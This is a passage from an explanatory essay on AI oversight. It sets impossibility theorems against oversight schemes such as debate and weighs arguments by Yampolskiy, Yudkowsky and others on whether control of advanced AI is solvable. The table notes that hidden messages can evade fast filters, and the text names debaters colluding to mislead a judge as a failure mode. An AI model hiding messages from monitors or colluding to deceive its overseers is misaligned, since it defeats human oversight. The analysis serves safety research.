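| No program can judge every program | Escapes, because questions have a size limit, unless the system under oversight can also consult J | Escapes, because it answers particular questions and doesn't certify all future behaviour | Escapes, because each debate is about a limited computation |
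| Agreeing on many values is expensive | Escapes if the overseer judges questions one at a time | Escapes if a limited range of questions is enough; a wider range needs more human answers | Escapes, because the judge settles one claim at a time |
| Fast filters can't find hidden messages | Could solve the puzzles, but couldn't decode a one-time pad without the key | Escapes only if the trained model is powerful enough to solve the puzzles | Escapes if Bob can solve the puzzles, but a secret key defeats him |
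| Tests can't distinguish aims that lead to the same behaviour in them | Applies to any real predictor; the construction assumes that it only predicts | Applies to the trained model and to the model that takes the human's place | Applies to both debaters, but an opponent can expose a false claim whatever its motive |

The last theorem applies to all three schemes. Christiano's proof assumes that Predict() does nothing but predict, and no finite number of correct predictions can confirm this. Debate depends least on this kind of assumption, because the judge doesn't need to know what the debaters want as long as one of them has both the ability and a reason to expose the other's false claims. But if both want the judge to reach the same false conclusion, their earlier debates may have given no sign of it.

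A scheme that doesn't meet a theorem's assumptions can still fail. For example, obfuscated arguments were a serious problem for the original form of debate, and none of the theorems in the table is about them.

### Is control a solvable problem?

*On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020), another version of the same paper, begins by noting that computer scientists usually establish that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. But Yampolskiy knew of no published proof, or even a rigorous argument, that anyone could control highly capable AI. He argues that full control is impossible and that the best we can hope for is safer AI, which he considers inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake.

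Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully control simple systems, such as a fixed tic-tac-toe program. J doesn't supply the missing proof that people can control a self-improving system. It would answer questions for somebody who already had a perfect predictor. That is very different from controlling a system that rewrites itself. But the lack of such a proof doesn't show that control is impossible, and people can look for one without knowing whether it exists, as mathematicians do with Goldbach's conjecture.

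Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, distinguishes two meanings of "impossible": ruled out by a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky admits to having always used the word in the second sense. A claim that nobody can build a friendly AI covers every possible mind and method, so one counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky guesses that a solution probably exists but that people won't find it soon enough. On this view, the main difficulty is practical, and theorems about arbitrary programs don't change it much.

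The two positions are closer than they sound. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites the theorems about harm, filtering and certification, but accepts that narrow, well-specified goals can be achievable under restricted conditions. Großmann rejects a general guarantee that a system will stay aligned in open-ended use. The theorems should discourage anyone who wants a certificate for every system in every situation, but they have much less to do with whether engineers can build one particular system that is safe enough, or build it soon enough.

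Christiano has mostly worked on these schemes by proposing a method and looking for cases that break it, such as random training questions, obfuscated arguments and the stolen diamond. Each counterexample defeats only one method, so it is much narrower than an impossibility theorem, but it is often more useful to someone designing the next method.
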